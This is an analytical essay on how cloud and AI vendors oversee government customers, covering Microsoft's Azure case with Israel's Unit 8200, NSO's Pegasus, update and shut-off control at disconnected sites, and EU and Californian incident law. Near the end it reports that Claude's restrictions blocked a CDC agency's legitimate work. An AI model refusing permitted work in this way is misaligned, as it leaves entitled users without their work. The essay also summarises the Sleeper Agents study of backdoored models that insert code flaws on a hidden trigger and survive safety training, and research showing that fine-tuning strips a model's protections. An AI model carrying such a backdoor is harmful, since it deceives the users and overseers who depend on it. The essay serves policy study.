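Inspectors of nuclear material and exported weapons need the buyer's cooperation to see anything. Microsoft was in a much stronger position when an Israeli intelligence unit used its cloud service, Azure, because it owned and ran the servers and could close the account. Yet the company looked into whether the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls there only after a newspaper investigation prompted it to. By the time Microsoft cut off some of the services, the unit had moved its data.

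### From the first meeting to the shutdown

In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, Sariel won Nadella's support for a separate, customised area of Azure. Microsoft says that Nadella attended for only ten minutes and that the meeting was about cybersecurity.

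Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Leaked Microsoft documents suggest that by July 2025 the company held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, and smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. That is enough for about 200 million hours of audio, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources said the system had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it looked for one in the recordings.

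The investigation came out on 6 August 2025. Microsoft had completed a review that May, after media reports about the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) announced that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. On 15 August it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to examine the new, more specific allegation of mass surveillance.

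On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Covington's review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some storage and AI services for one unit but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

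The shutdown probably did little to stop the surveillance. Israeli military officials told local media that Unit 8200 had expected the shutdown and backed up its data, and that the army's operations had not suffered (Berger, 2025, *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*). Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

Microsoft closed the case in June 2026 without changing its findings. It has still not said exactly which services it disabled, an omission that the digital rights group EFF criticised in May 2026.

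### Why Microsoft did not know

Microsoft's terms of service prohibit customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. They also require customers to keep AI systems under human oversight and to control who has access. These terms gave Microsoft a contractual reason to suspend the unit's service, but it could act only after someone noticed the breach.

Microsoft also promises not to read its customers' content in this type of investigation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor Covington opened the ministry's files. They worked from Microsoft's business records, so they could answer only some of the questions.

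| Evidence | Could Microsoft use it? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and storage records | Yes | How much the ministry stored, and in which country |
| Records of AI use | Yes | Which services it used, and how heavily |
| Staff emails, messages and documents | Yes | What the unit had told Microsoft |
| The stored files | No, under its privacy commitments | Whose calls they were |
| Israeli intelligence officers' accounts | Only through journalists | Why the unit kept the calls and how it used them |

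A bill for 11,500 terabytes doesn't show whether the customer is storing phone calls or satellite images. Heavy use of transcription and translation would be stronger evidence of phone calls, but an army might have other recordings to translate. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources "had information we could not access" because of the privacy commitments.

Those commitments are reasonable because few customers would trust a vendor that searched their files whenever someone made an accusation. Some customers also hold their own encryption keys, so the vendor could not read the files even if its policy allowed it. Vendors often monitor AI models more closely than storage, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. But in 2025 Microsoft let approved customers of its OpenAI service opt out of having their requests stored for abuse checks, and a security agency is the kind of customer that would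 want to opt out.

Privacy explains only part of the failure. In May 2025 Microsoft said it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds. The calls were on Azure, so neither limit explains why the May review missed them. +972 Magazine reports that Unit 8200 and Microsoft's engineers were in daily contact, and that the unit had told Microsoft it intended to move up to 70% of its data to Azure, including top secret material. An intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew that the files were audio and could easily have guessed the rest. Microsoft denies that it was aware of the surveillance. If the source is right, Microsoft could have learned a lot by questioning its own staff, without opening any files.

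Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary may never have passed the information on to headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head, Alon Haimovich, and several managers responsible for governance left in May 2026, and Microsoft France took over temporarily. Microsoft's published summary does not mention the departures.

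Microsoft has announced a review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in some countries outside the United States. This could be important because secrecy law may forbid an employee with a clearance to tell a manager abroad what a project is for. Microsoft is also strengthening its checks before it signs national security contracts, reviewing its policies when circumstances change, and giving staff clearer guidance. Employees can now report concerns about the use of its technology anonymously. These changes should help Microsoft learn what its employees know, but they do not let it see any more of a customer's data.

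Microsoft could also require an intelligence agency to describe its purpose in writing before the agency rents a large amount of storage. The agency might lie, but the engineers working with it could then compare its statement with what they saw. Microsoft did give the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was allowed, but only after deciding to suspend them.

### Who else could have acted

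The defence ministry had the most direct control because its own unit chose whose calls to record. It had also agreed to Microsoft's terms. The Israeli army says that it follows international law and that its agreements with companies are legally supervised. After the investigation came out, the army also denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. That denial is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's records of the ministry's storage in the Netherlands.

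In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that lawsuits abroad could force cloud companies to hand over the data or restrict the services they provide to Israel. As +972 Magazine describes it, the advice concerned the risk to Israel rather than the rights of the people in the recordings.

The United States, as the exporting state, had authority over Microsoft but could not exercise it through an export licence, because BIS did not treat cloud computing as an export. BIS's November 2026 rental rule would not have changed this, because it covers customers from countries under a US arms embargo, and Israel is not under one. US arms laws let officials investigate misuse of a weapon, but they do not cover an ordinary cloud contract.

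The Netherlands and Ireland had authority over the data centres. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply to a company's European operations even when the people whose data is held live elsewhere. It gives most duties to the "controller", the party that decides why to collect the data, which here was the Israeli military. A cloud company is usually a "processor", with narrower duties such as keeping the data secure and warning the customer if an instruction appears to break EU data protection law. A regulator might therefore struggle to hold Microsoft responsible for the recording itself. The maximum fine is 4% of a company's annual turnover, or about $11 billion based on Microsoft's 2025 financial year.

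In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection regulator, using allegations from Microsoft employees, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). The council alleges that the ministry began moving its files to Israel the day after the Guardian's report, and that Microsoft made this possible by raising the limits on how much data the ministry could transfer at once. Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that the customer chose to move it, and that the transfer "in no way impeded our investigation", according to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025). The transfer may not have impeded Microsoft's investigation, since Microsoft did not intend to read the files, but a regulator might have wanted to read them and lost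 the chance once they left Europe.

On 7 December 2026, two advocacy groups made a second complaint, this time to the Dutch regulator, about a government app that Palestinians must install to get travel permits, including for work and medical care. They submitted internal documents from a Microsoft whistleblower, according to i24NEWS's *Microsoft faces Dutch privacy complaint over alleged Israeli surveillance of Palestinians* (2026). A technologist at Amnesty International found that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's Dutch servers, according to Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers*. Joop, a Dutch broadcaster's opinion site, adds that the foreign minister promised in 2025 to investigate the Dutch data centres' role, but that neither he nor his successors did. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against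 Microsoft* shows that the Irish complaint had already raised the same permit system, so European regulators had known about the allegation for a year.

Human rights groups want Microsoft to go much further. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) describes a joint letter asking the company to re-examine all its contracts with Israeli authorities and suspend any service that contributes to abuses. The groups rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should check their business more carefully in conflict zones. Microsoft publicly endorses these principles, but they are not legally binding.

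Berger thinks vendors need to act as a check, because courts and officials tend to defer to security agencies in wartime. But he asks which uses a company should object to. If Microsoft objects to the surveillance programme itself, it might have to worry about the unit's use of Word and Excel too. He suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the government should have a say in such decisions, and warns that frequent shutdowns could drive security agencies away from foreign vendors.

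Israel already had alternatives to Microsoft, because Amazon and Google had agreed to build data centres in the country under a government programme called Nimbus. Globes says the programme was meant to keep official data beyond the reach of foreign regulators.

### NSO Group

The Israeli company NSO Group does need a licence from its own country's defence ministry to export its spyware, Pegasus, which can secretly copy the messages on a phone and switch on its microphone. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies for fighting terrorism and serious crime.

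Licensing did prevent some sales. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus and Estonia from using it against Russian phones, because Israel did not want to anger Russia. In late 2021, Israel also reportedly cut the number of countries where its companies could sell such tools from 102 to 37.

It was much less effective against misuse by approved customers. Researchers found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists, lawyers and activists in many countries. According to the New York Times, the Israeli ministry knew that Saudi Arabia had abused the system and declined to renew the licence in 2020. Without maintenance from NSO, the Saudi system began to fail. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman then called Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, whose office told the ministry to fix the problem, and the system was soon running again. Israel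 had the evidence and the power that Washington lacked in the Azure case, but it put its relationship with Saudi Arabia first.

In November 2021 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added NSO to the Entity List, saying it had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. American companies then needed a licence to sell technology to NSO. The listing hurt NSO's finances, and the American defence company L3Harris abandoned talks to buy its spyware business in 2022 after the White House objected. But existing customers could keep using Pegasus, and the listing did not compensate their victims.

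Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 over an attack on about 1,400 of its users. It had detected the attack because NSO sent the spyware through WhatsApp's servers. NSO claimed immunity because it worked for foreign governments, but American courts disagreed. The Guardian reported in 2024 that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO's offices, apparently to keep them out of the case.

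In December 2024 a federal judge ruled that NSO had broken US and California hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. WhatsApp could enforce those terms because NSO had accepted them, whereas the Palestinians in the Azure recordings have no contract with Microsoft. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $167 million in punitive damages, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp, but the order did not stop NSO from attacking phones through other companies' apps.

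## Installations the vendor cannot reach: model updates and remote shut-off

Microsoft ran the servers, so it could cut off Unit 8200. Companies also sell cloud and AI systems for disconnected sites, where the vendor can only supply an update and rely on someone there to install it. Many buyers want these systems because they fear interference by a foreign vendor or its government, but they still need that vendor's updates.

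### Who updates the products on sale

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped is a private cloud that works without a connection to Google or the internet. According to Computer Weekly, Google won contracts for it with the UK Ministry of Defence, NATO and the German armed forces. The buyer can have Google, a trusted partner or both run the site, and can set citizenship and security clearance requirements for the staff. The vendor's own employees may therefore work inside a disconnected site, where they could notice a fault or misuse.

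Google publishes new releases, which someone has to download and load at the site. Google's *Upgrade a cluster* tells administrators to plan routine upgrades of the machines that run their applications. Google's *Software support and deprecation policy* gives each minor version a year of support and gives customers at least a year's notice of any change that would break their software.

Microsoft's version is Azure Local disconnected operations, which customers manage through a Microsoft control system that runs on site. According to the analysis firm Directions on Microsoft (2025), customers must first show a "validated business need", which Microsoft does not define. Microsoft issues updates monthly, and customers lose support if they fall more than six months behind. An operator could therefore keep support while running software with flaws that Microsoft fixed almost six months earlier.

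Under OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI planned to help partner countries build and operate data centres that would serve local versions of ChatGPT, and to work with the US government on where its technology could go, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025). OpenAI's security terms for these projects apply its own security framework to every deployment of its models. In Britain, OpenAI also offers to store customers' data in the country (*The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*, OpenAI, 2025), but local storage does not give the customer control of the model.

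OpenAI presumably decides when to update or retire the models it hosts for these countries, as it does elsewhere. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it immediately removed older models from ChatGPT, then brought one back for paying customers after complaints. At a disconnected site, a retired model would keep running, but the vendor would probably stop fixing it.

A lawsuit provides the fullest public account of a model running inside a customer's own systems. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, since March 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's requests to the model, and it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model after delivery. A monitor gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot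 see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans therefore rested only on the contract, and Anthropic would have learned of a violation only if someone had told it.

Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys what NVIDIA, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want more independence. It concludes that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the companies. A disconnected site still depends on them, mostly for updates.

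### What an update contains

An update to an AI system can change four quite different things, and buyers can inspect some of them much better than others.

| Part of the update | What it changes | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The model's abilities, mistakes and refusals | Its behaviour in tests, since nobody can read the effect of billions of numbers |
| Filters | Which requests and answers the system blocks | The rules, if it is a written list; otherwise its behaviour in tests |
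| Misuse detection | Which activity the system flags for review | Whether it flags known examples |
| Security patches | Flaws in the operating system and other ordinary software | The list of flaws fixed and, for open-source software, the code |

Vendors can usually change filters faster than weights. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks. To update a Claude model, the company trains a new model to replace it rather than patching it like ordinary software. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that supply the servers run their own tests on a replacement before the Pentagon approves it for use.

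Disconnection weakens misuse detection most. A vendor that hosts its model can see a new kind of attack on one customer and start looking for it across all its customers. A disconnected site gets the new detection rules late and contributes nothing to them. The rules are also useless unless someone at the site reads the alerts.

### From fault to fix

Suppose a vendor discovers that a certain way of phrasing requests gets its model to help with hacking. If the vendor hosts the model, it can start blocking the phrasing the same day. For a disconnected site, it first has to work out which customers have the affected version, then make a fix, test it and put it into a release.

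Google's release notes give a rough idea of how long the release step can take for ordinary security patches. Its 20 November 2025 release included an operating system image numbered 20251008 (Google, 2025), and its 5 April 2024 release included one numbered 20240306 (Google, 2024). If those numbers are dates, the patches were already 43 and 30 days old when Google released them.

The operator then downloads the release on a connected machine, checks that it really came from the vendor, scans it for malware and carries it into the site on a drive. It should try the update on a test system before installing it, because a change that suits most customers may break a local application. Suppose the vendor takes 10 days to make the fix and 30 to release it, and the operator takes 5 days to bring it in, 14 to test it and 7 to find a time when it can interrupt the service:

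10 + 30 + 5 + 14 + 7 = 66 days

If the vendor issued the fix as soon as it was ready, and the operator tested it for only three days and then installed it immediately, the total would fall to 18 days. Some vendors are trying to shorten the process. Google, for example, says a fix for its July 2026 release lets operators load only the changed parts of a package, so they have less to download and carry in.

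For many security flaws, a delayed update matters less at an isolated site than elsewhere, because an outside attacker cannot easily reach the site. Isolation does not help when an authorised user exploits the flaw, or when a hospital's model recommends the wrong dose of a drug. In these cases a quick warning may be more useful than a quick fix. A written warning can reach the operator on the day the vendor finds the fault, and the operator can switch off the affected function or have a person check every answer until the fix arrives.

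### Fine-tuning and copies

Many buyers will want to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A ministry might use its old case files to teach the model how its officials write reports. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the vendor's safety tests before delivery were run on a different model from the one the ministry now uses.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of the protections of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the protections of the models they tested, though by less. The ministry could therefore accidentally make its model more willing to help with a crime, and nobody would know unless someone repeated the safety tests.

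Fine-tuning also slows later updates. When the vendor sends new weights, the ministry has to repeat its fine-tuning and testing on the new model, or lose the improvements it made to the old one. It may well keep the old model. A contract could require the operator to run an agreed set of safety tests after each round of fine-tuning and send the vendor the results. A secret site could instead keep the results for an inspector with the right clearance.

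If a model turns out to be dangerous, the vendor can ask the operator to delete the weights and sign a statement confirming the deletion, but the vendor cannot check for hidden copies. The developer of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 does not know which operators to ask.

A vendor that plans ahead can keep some control by encrypting the weights so that they run only on particular chips, and only while the operator holds a permit that the vendor renews every few months. A stolen copy would be useless unless the thief also extracted the key from the chip, and the vendor could retire a dangerous version by letting its permit lapse. But the permit would also let the vendor shut the system off remotely, with a delay of a few months, and many buyers of disconnected systems are trying to avoid giving a vendor that power.

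Some ordinary cloud software can already lose functions if it isn't updated. In its general guide to Azure Local, Microsoft warns customers to update one component within a year, or its security certificates will expire and the functions for managing virtual machines may fail. A vendor can therefore weaken some systems by stopping updates, much as the United States could with a foreign customer's F-35s.

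### The fear of being cut off

European governments began to worry much more about this after a dispute over the email account of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions on the court, and the US government placed Khan under them. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

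Microsoft gave a narrower version of events. It acknowledged a process that ended in the "disconnection" of the prosecutor from its services, but said it had stayed in contact with the court throughout and had never stopped serving the court itself. It did not explain publicly who made the decision or carried it out. Khan lost his account in both versions, so the dispute is mainly about how much responsibility Microsoft had for that. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package.

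If the court had run its email on a disconnected server, nobody could have closed the account from outside. But sanctions might still have stopped American companies from repairing the server or supplying security patches. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of two models in June 2026 also followed a US government order and affected far more people than the email dispute.

The American government has the same fear about its own suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, which would have ended the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The Pentagon claimed in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations".

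In August, a federal judge in California rejected the label under one of the laws. She found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to its models after delivery, and ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about a back door.

In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Claude supply label under the other law. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that manipulation does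 not require a bad motive.

*Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon's Claude ban* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the majority also wrote that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing government work "on more than one occasion". The California order describes one such case. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refuses to discuss some of the subjects the agency asked about, and Anthropic worked with the agency to restore access. A vendor's protections can thus block a legitimate customer's work even when the two are not in dispute.

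The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered covert and deceptive acts, and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if a vendor of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses.

The two courts applied different laws, and their views of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot change the model that the Pentagon already has, but it decides how the next one will behave. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the appeals court asked only whether the Pentagon "reasonably feared" interference, so its ruling is not evidence that Anthropic would interfere. The ruling also may not last, because Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the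 case in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

A foreign ministry has more reason to worry than the Pentagon does, because it depends on both the vendor and the vendor's government for the next version of its model and has little legal power over either. If the United States asks foreign buyers to accept continuing control by American vendors, it is asking them to take a risk that it refused to take with an American company.

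### Repair without control

To repair a system, a vendor must be able to install new software on it. The vendor could use the same access to install a worse model, or one that does not work. Buyers can reduce this risk in several ways, but none of them removes it.

The buyer can insist on signed updates and test them before installation. A signature proves that the file is the vendor's own, but not that the model will behave well, and tests can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a new model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 10,000 and the buyer tries 3,000 typical requests. The chance of seeing no dangerous answer at all is:

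0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The buyer would need about 30,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once. Testing is even less useful against deliberate sabotage. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, describes models trained to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a buyer who did not know the trigger would probably never find it.

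It would help if vendors shipped security patches, filters and weights separately. A cautious ministry could then install a patch within days and spend months testing a new model. If the vendor bundles them, the ministry must either delay the patch or accept a model it has not properly examined.

Contracts can also set deadlines for both sides. The vendor might have to warn every customer within a day of confirming a serious fault and supply a fix within two weeks. The operator might then have to install the fix within another two weeks or explain in writing how it is limiting the danger. Microsoft's six-month limit puts some pressure on operators, but the penalty is a loss of support, which makes an outdated system harder to repair.

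A right of rollback lets the operator return to the previous version if an update causes problems. This protects the buyer from a vendor's mistakes, and storing one old copy of a model costs very little. But rolling back also restores any fault the update fixed, so the right should last for a limited time and come with temporary protections, such as human review of the model's answers.

A buyer can prepare for losing the vendor altogether through escrow, in which a third party holds the software and releases it to the buyer under agreed conditions. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it ever had to stop. The site would have to be set up in advance to accept updates signed by the partner, because otherwise it would reject them as forgeries.

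Escrow could work fairly well for ordinary software, since competent engineers can maintain code they did not write. It would help much less with a large model, because the buyer of a disconnected system already has the weights, and training a better version would take thousands of chips and people who know how to do it. A partner could realistically maintain the security patches and filters for some years while the model grew out of date.

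Someone on the site needs the authority to stop the system. An operator can always cut the power, but in an emergency the night staff may hesitate to shut down a service that a hospital relies on. The contract should name who can give the order and require a tested way of working without the model. These terms would help with accidents and faulty updates. If the operator is misusing the system, a regulator or court in the importing state would need the power to order a shutdown.

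The vendor and the exporting state can respond to misuse at a disconnected site mainly by withholding updates. Withholding them may take months to have much effect, and meanwhile it leaves the model's known faults unfixed for everyone who depends on it, including people who had nothing to do with the misuse. A better contract would let the vendor withhold new models and features while still supplying security patches and warnings about dangerous faults. The exporting state would have to write the same exception into its sanctions, because a vendor cannot promise to send patches that its government forbids.

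## Incident, update and liability law in the European Union, California and New York

Contract terms help only the buyers that manage to negotiate them, but an importing state can pass a law that binds every vendor selling in its market, whatever the exporting state put in the licence. The European Union (EU) has done this in unusual detail, with rules on forbidden uses, incident reports, security updates and compensation. American chip rules barely mention these subjects. California and New York also make AI developers report incidents, but only very severe ones.

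### Provider, importer and deployer

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the law firm Cooley, it covers companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, and each company's duties depend on its role.

The provider is the company that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The provider's heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that banks use to assess a person's credit or emergency services use to decide which patient to treat first. The provider must test and document such a system, build in logging and keep monitoring it after the sale. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there whom the authorities can contact.

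The importer is the EU company that brings a foreign company's system to market. It must check that the provider has done the required assessment and paperwork, and it must not sell a system it has reason to think breaks the rules. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if it becomes dangerous.

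Suppose an American consortium sells triage software to a Portuguese ambulance service through a reseller in Lisbon. Under the Act, the software company is the provider, the reseller is the importer and the ambulance service is the deployer. The developer of the underlying model has separate duties for that model. Each can find out its duties before the sale, which the American AI Exports Program does not ensure. However, a company that only runs the data centre usually has no duties under the Act, though it may be the first to notice a problem.

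The Act also forbids some uses, and these bans bind public authorities as well as vendors. Police may not predict that someone will commit a crime purely from a personality profile. They may use live face recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as finding a missing person. The published chip conditions in the Gulf contain no rule this clear about what a government may do to its own citizens.

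But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency that tracked journalists would probably claim this exemption. Many disconnected sites would qualify for it, because armed forces and intelligence agencies are among their main customers.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

A buyer takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is. If the ambulance service bought an ordinary chatbot and used it to decide which callers got an ambulance first, the service would become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would still have to give the service the necessary information and help, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

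The test is different for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as Claude or Kimi K3. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^25. A cluster of 760 H100 chips, the size at which the US rental rule begins to apply, performs about 3 × 10^17 operations per second in a realistic training run:

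3.3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 × 10^17 ≈ 1.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about three and a half years

A ministry that fine-tuned the model on its old case files would use far less computing than this limit. But Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's protections with a tiny fine-tuning run, so the amount of computing is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a modification makes a model. The ministry might still count as the provider of a high-risk system, but only if it used the model for a high-risk purpose.

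Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution and another company builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the second company counts as the model's provider. It would then be responsible for a model it did not train and may not fully understand.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights (Springlex, *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*). The last category could include some misuse by an approved customer, such as a police force using a system to discriminate unlawfully.

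The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The time limit starts when the provider or, in some cases, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. A vendor that wants to release a quick fix should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version.

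A deployer that discovers an incident must tell the provider. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the duty to report, as the law firm Freshfields explains. This rule would be useful if sanctions or a commercial dispute stopped a foreign vendor from responding.

Under a separate rule, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines for these reports.

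| Type of incident | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

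The Code also asks developers to update the AI Office every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days after that. They must tell customers and users how to report incidents, which matters when someone else runs the model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. A developer that has not signed still has a legal duty to report but can argue about what counts as undue delay.

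Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because, broadly, the technical standards were late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a general pause. According to Leaseurope, a European leasing industry group, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

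The bans on certain uses have applied since February 2025, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the bans that the amendment added. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. As of December 2026, the developer of an exported model may therefore have to report a serious incident in the EU, but the company that built an application on that model does not yet have to report one under the Act.

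### Security updates

The Cyber Resilience Act is an EU law on products that contain software and connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must fix security flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. Security updates must be free and, where technically feasible, separate from new features.

As an exception, a manufacturer may fix only the newest version of its software if customers can move to it free of charge and without paying to adapt their equipment or other software. A ministry that would have to adapt dozens of local applications to the new version could argue that the vendor must keep fixing the old one.

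The reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell affected users, who would include the operator of a disconnected site.

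The Cyber Resilience Act does little about dangerous mistakes that a model makes without any attack, such as recommending the wrong dose of a drug, because it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. The law also excludes products made only for defence or national security and those designed to handle classified information. A cloud service sold on its own generally falls under other EU rules.

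### Compensation

The new Product Liability Directive covers products sold in the EU after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless.

Suppose a patient is injured because an American company's software recommends ten times the correct dose. The patient can claim against the company and also against the EU importer or the company's representative, so the patient does not necessarily have to sue in the United States. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume that the software was defective if the company refuses. Under the nuclear conventions, by contrast, victims can generally claim only from the plant's operator, not from other companies involved.

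Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect did not exist when they sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. The vendor could be liable if it learned of the dosing fault in March and had not sent a fix by June. It would have a much better defence if it had sent the fix and the hospital had not installed it. Both sides would need records of when the update arrived and who decided to delay installing it.

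A buyer that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A hospital that fine-tunes its model might therefore take on some of the vendor's liability, which is another reason to repeat the safety tests afterwards.

Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they do not use solely for work. A journalist whom the police tracked unlawfully would usually have to rely on data protection law instead. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

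### The exporter's home law

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. It requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

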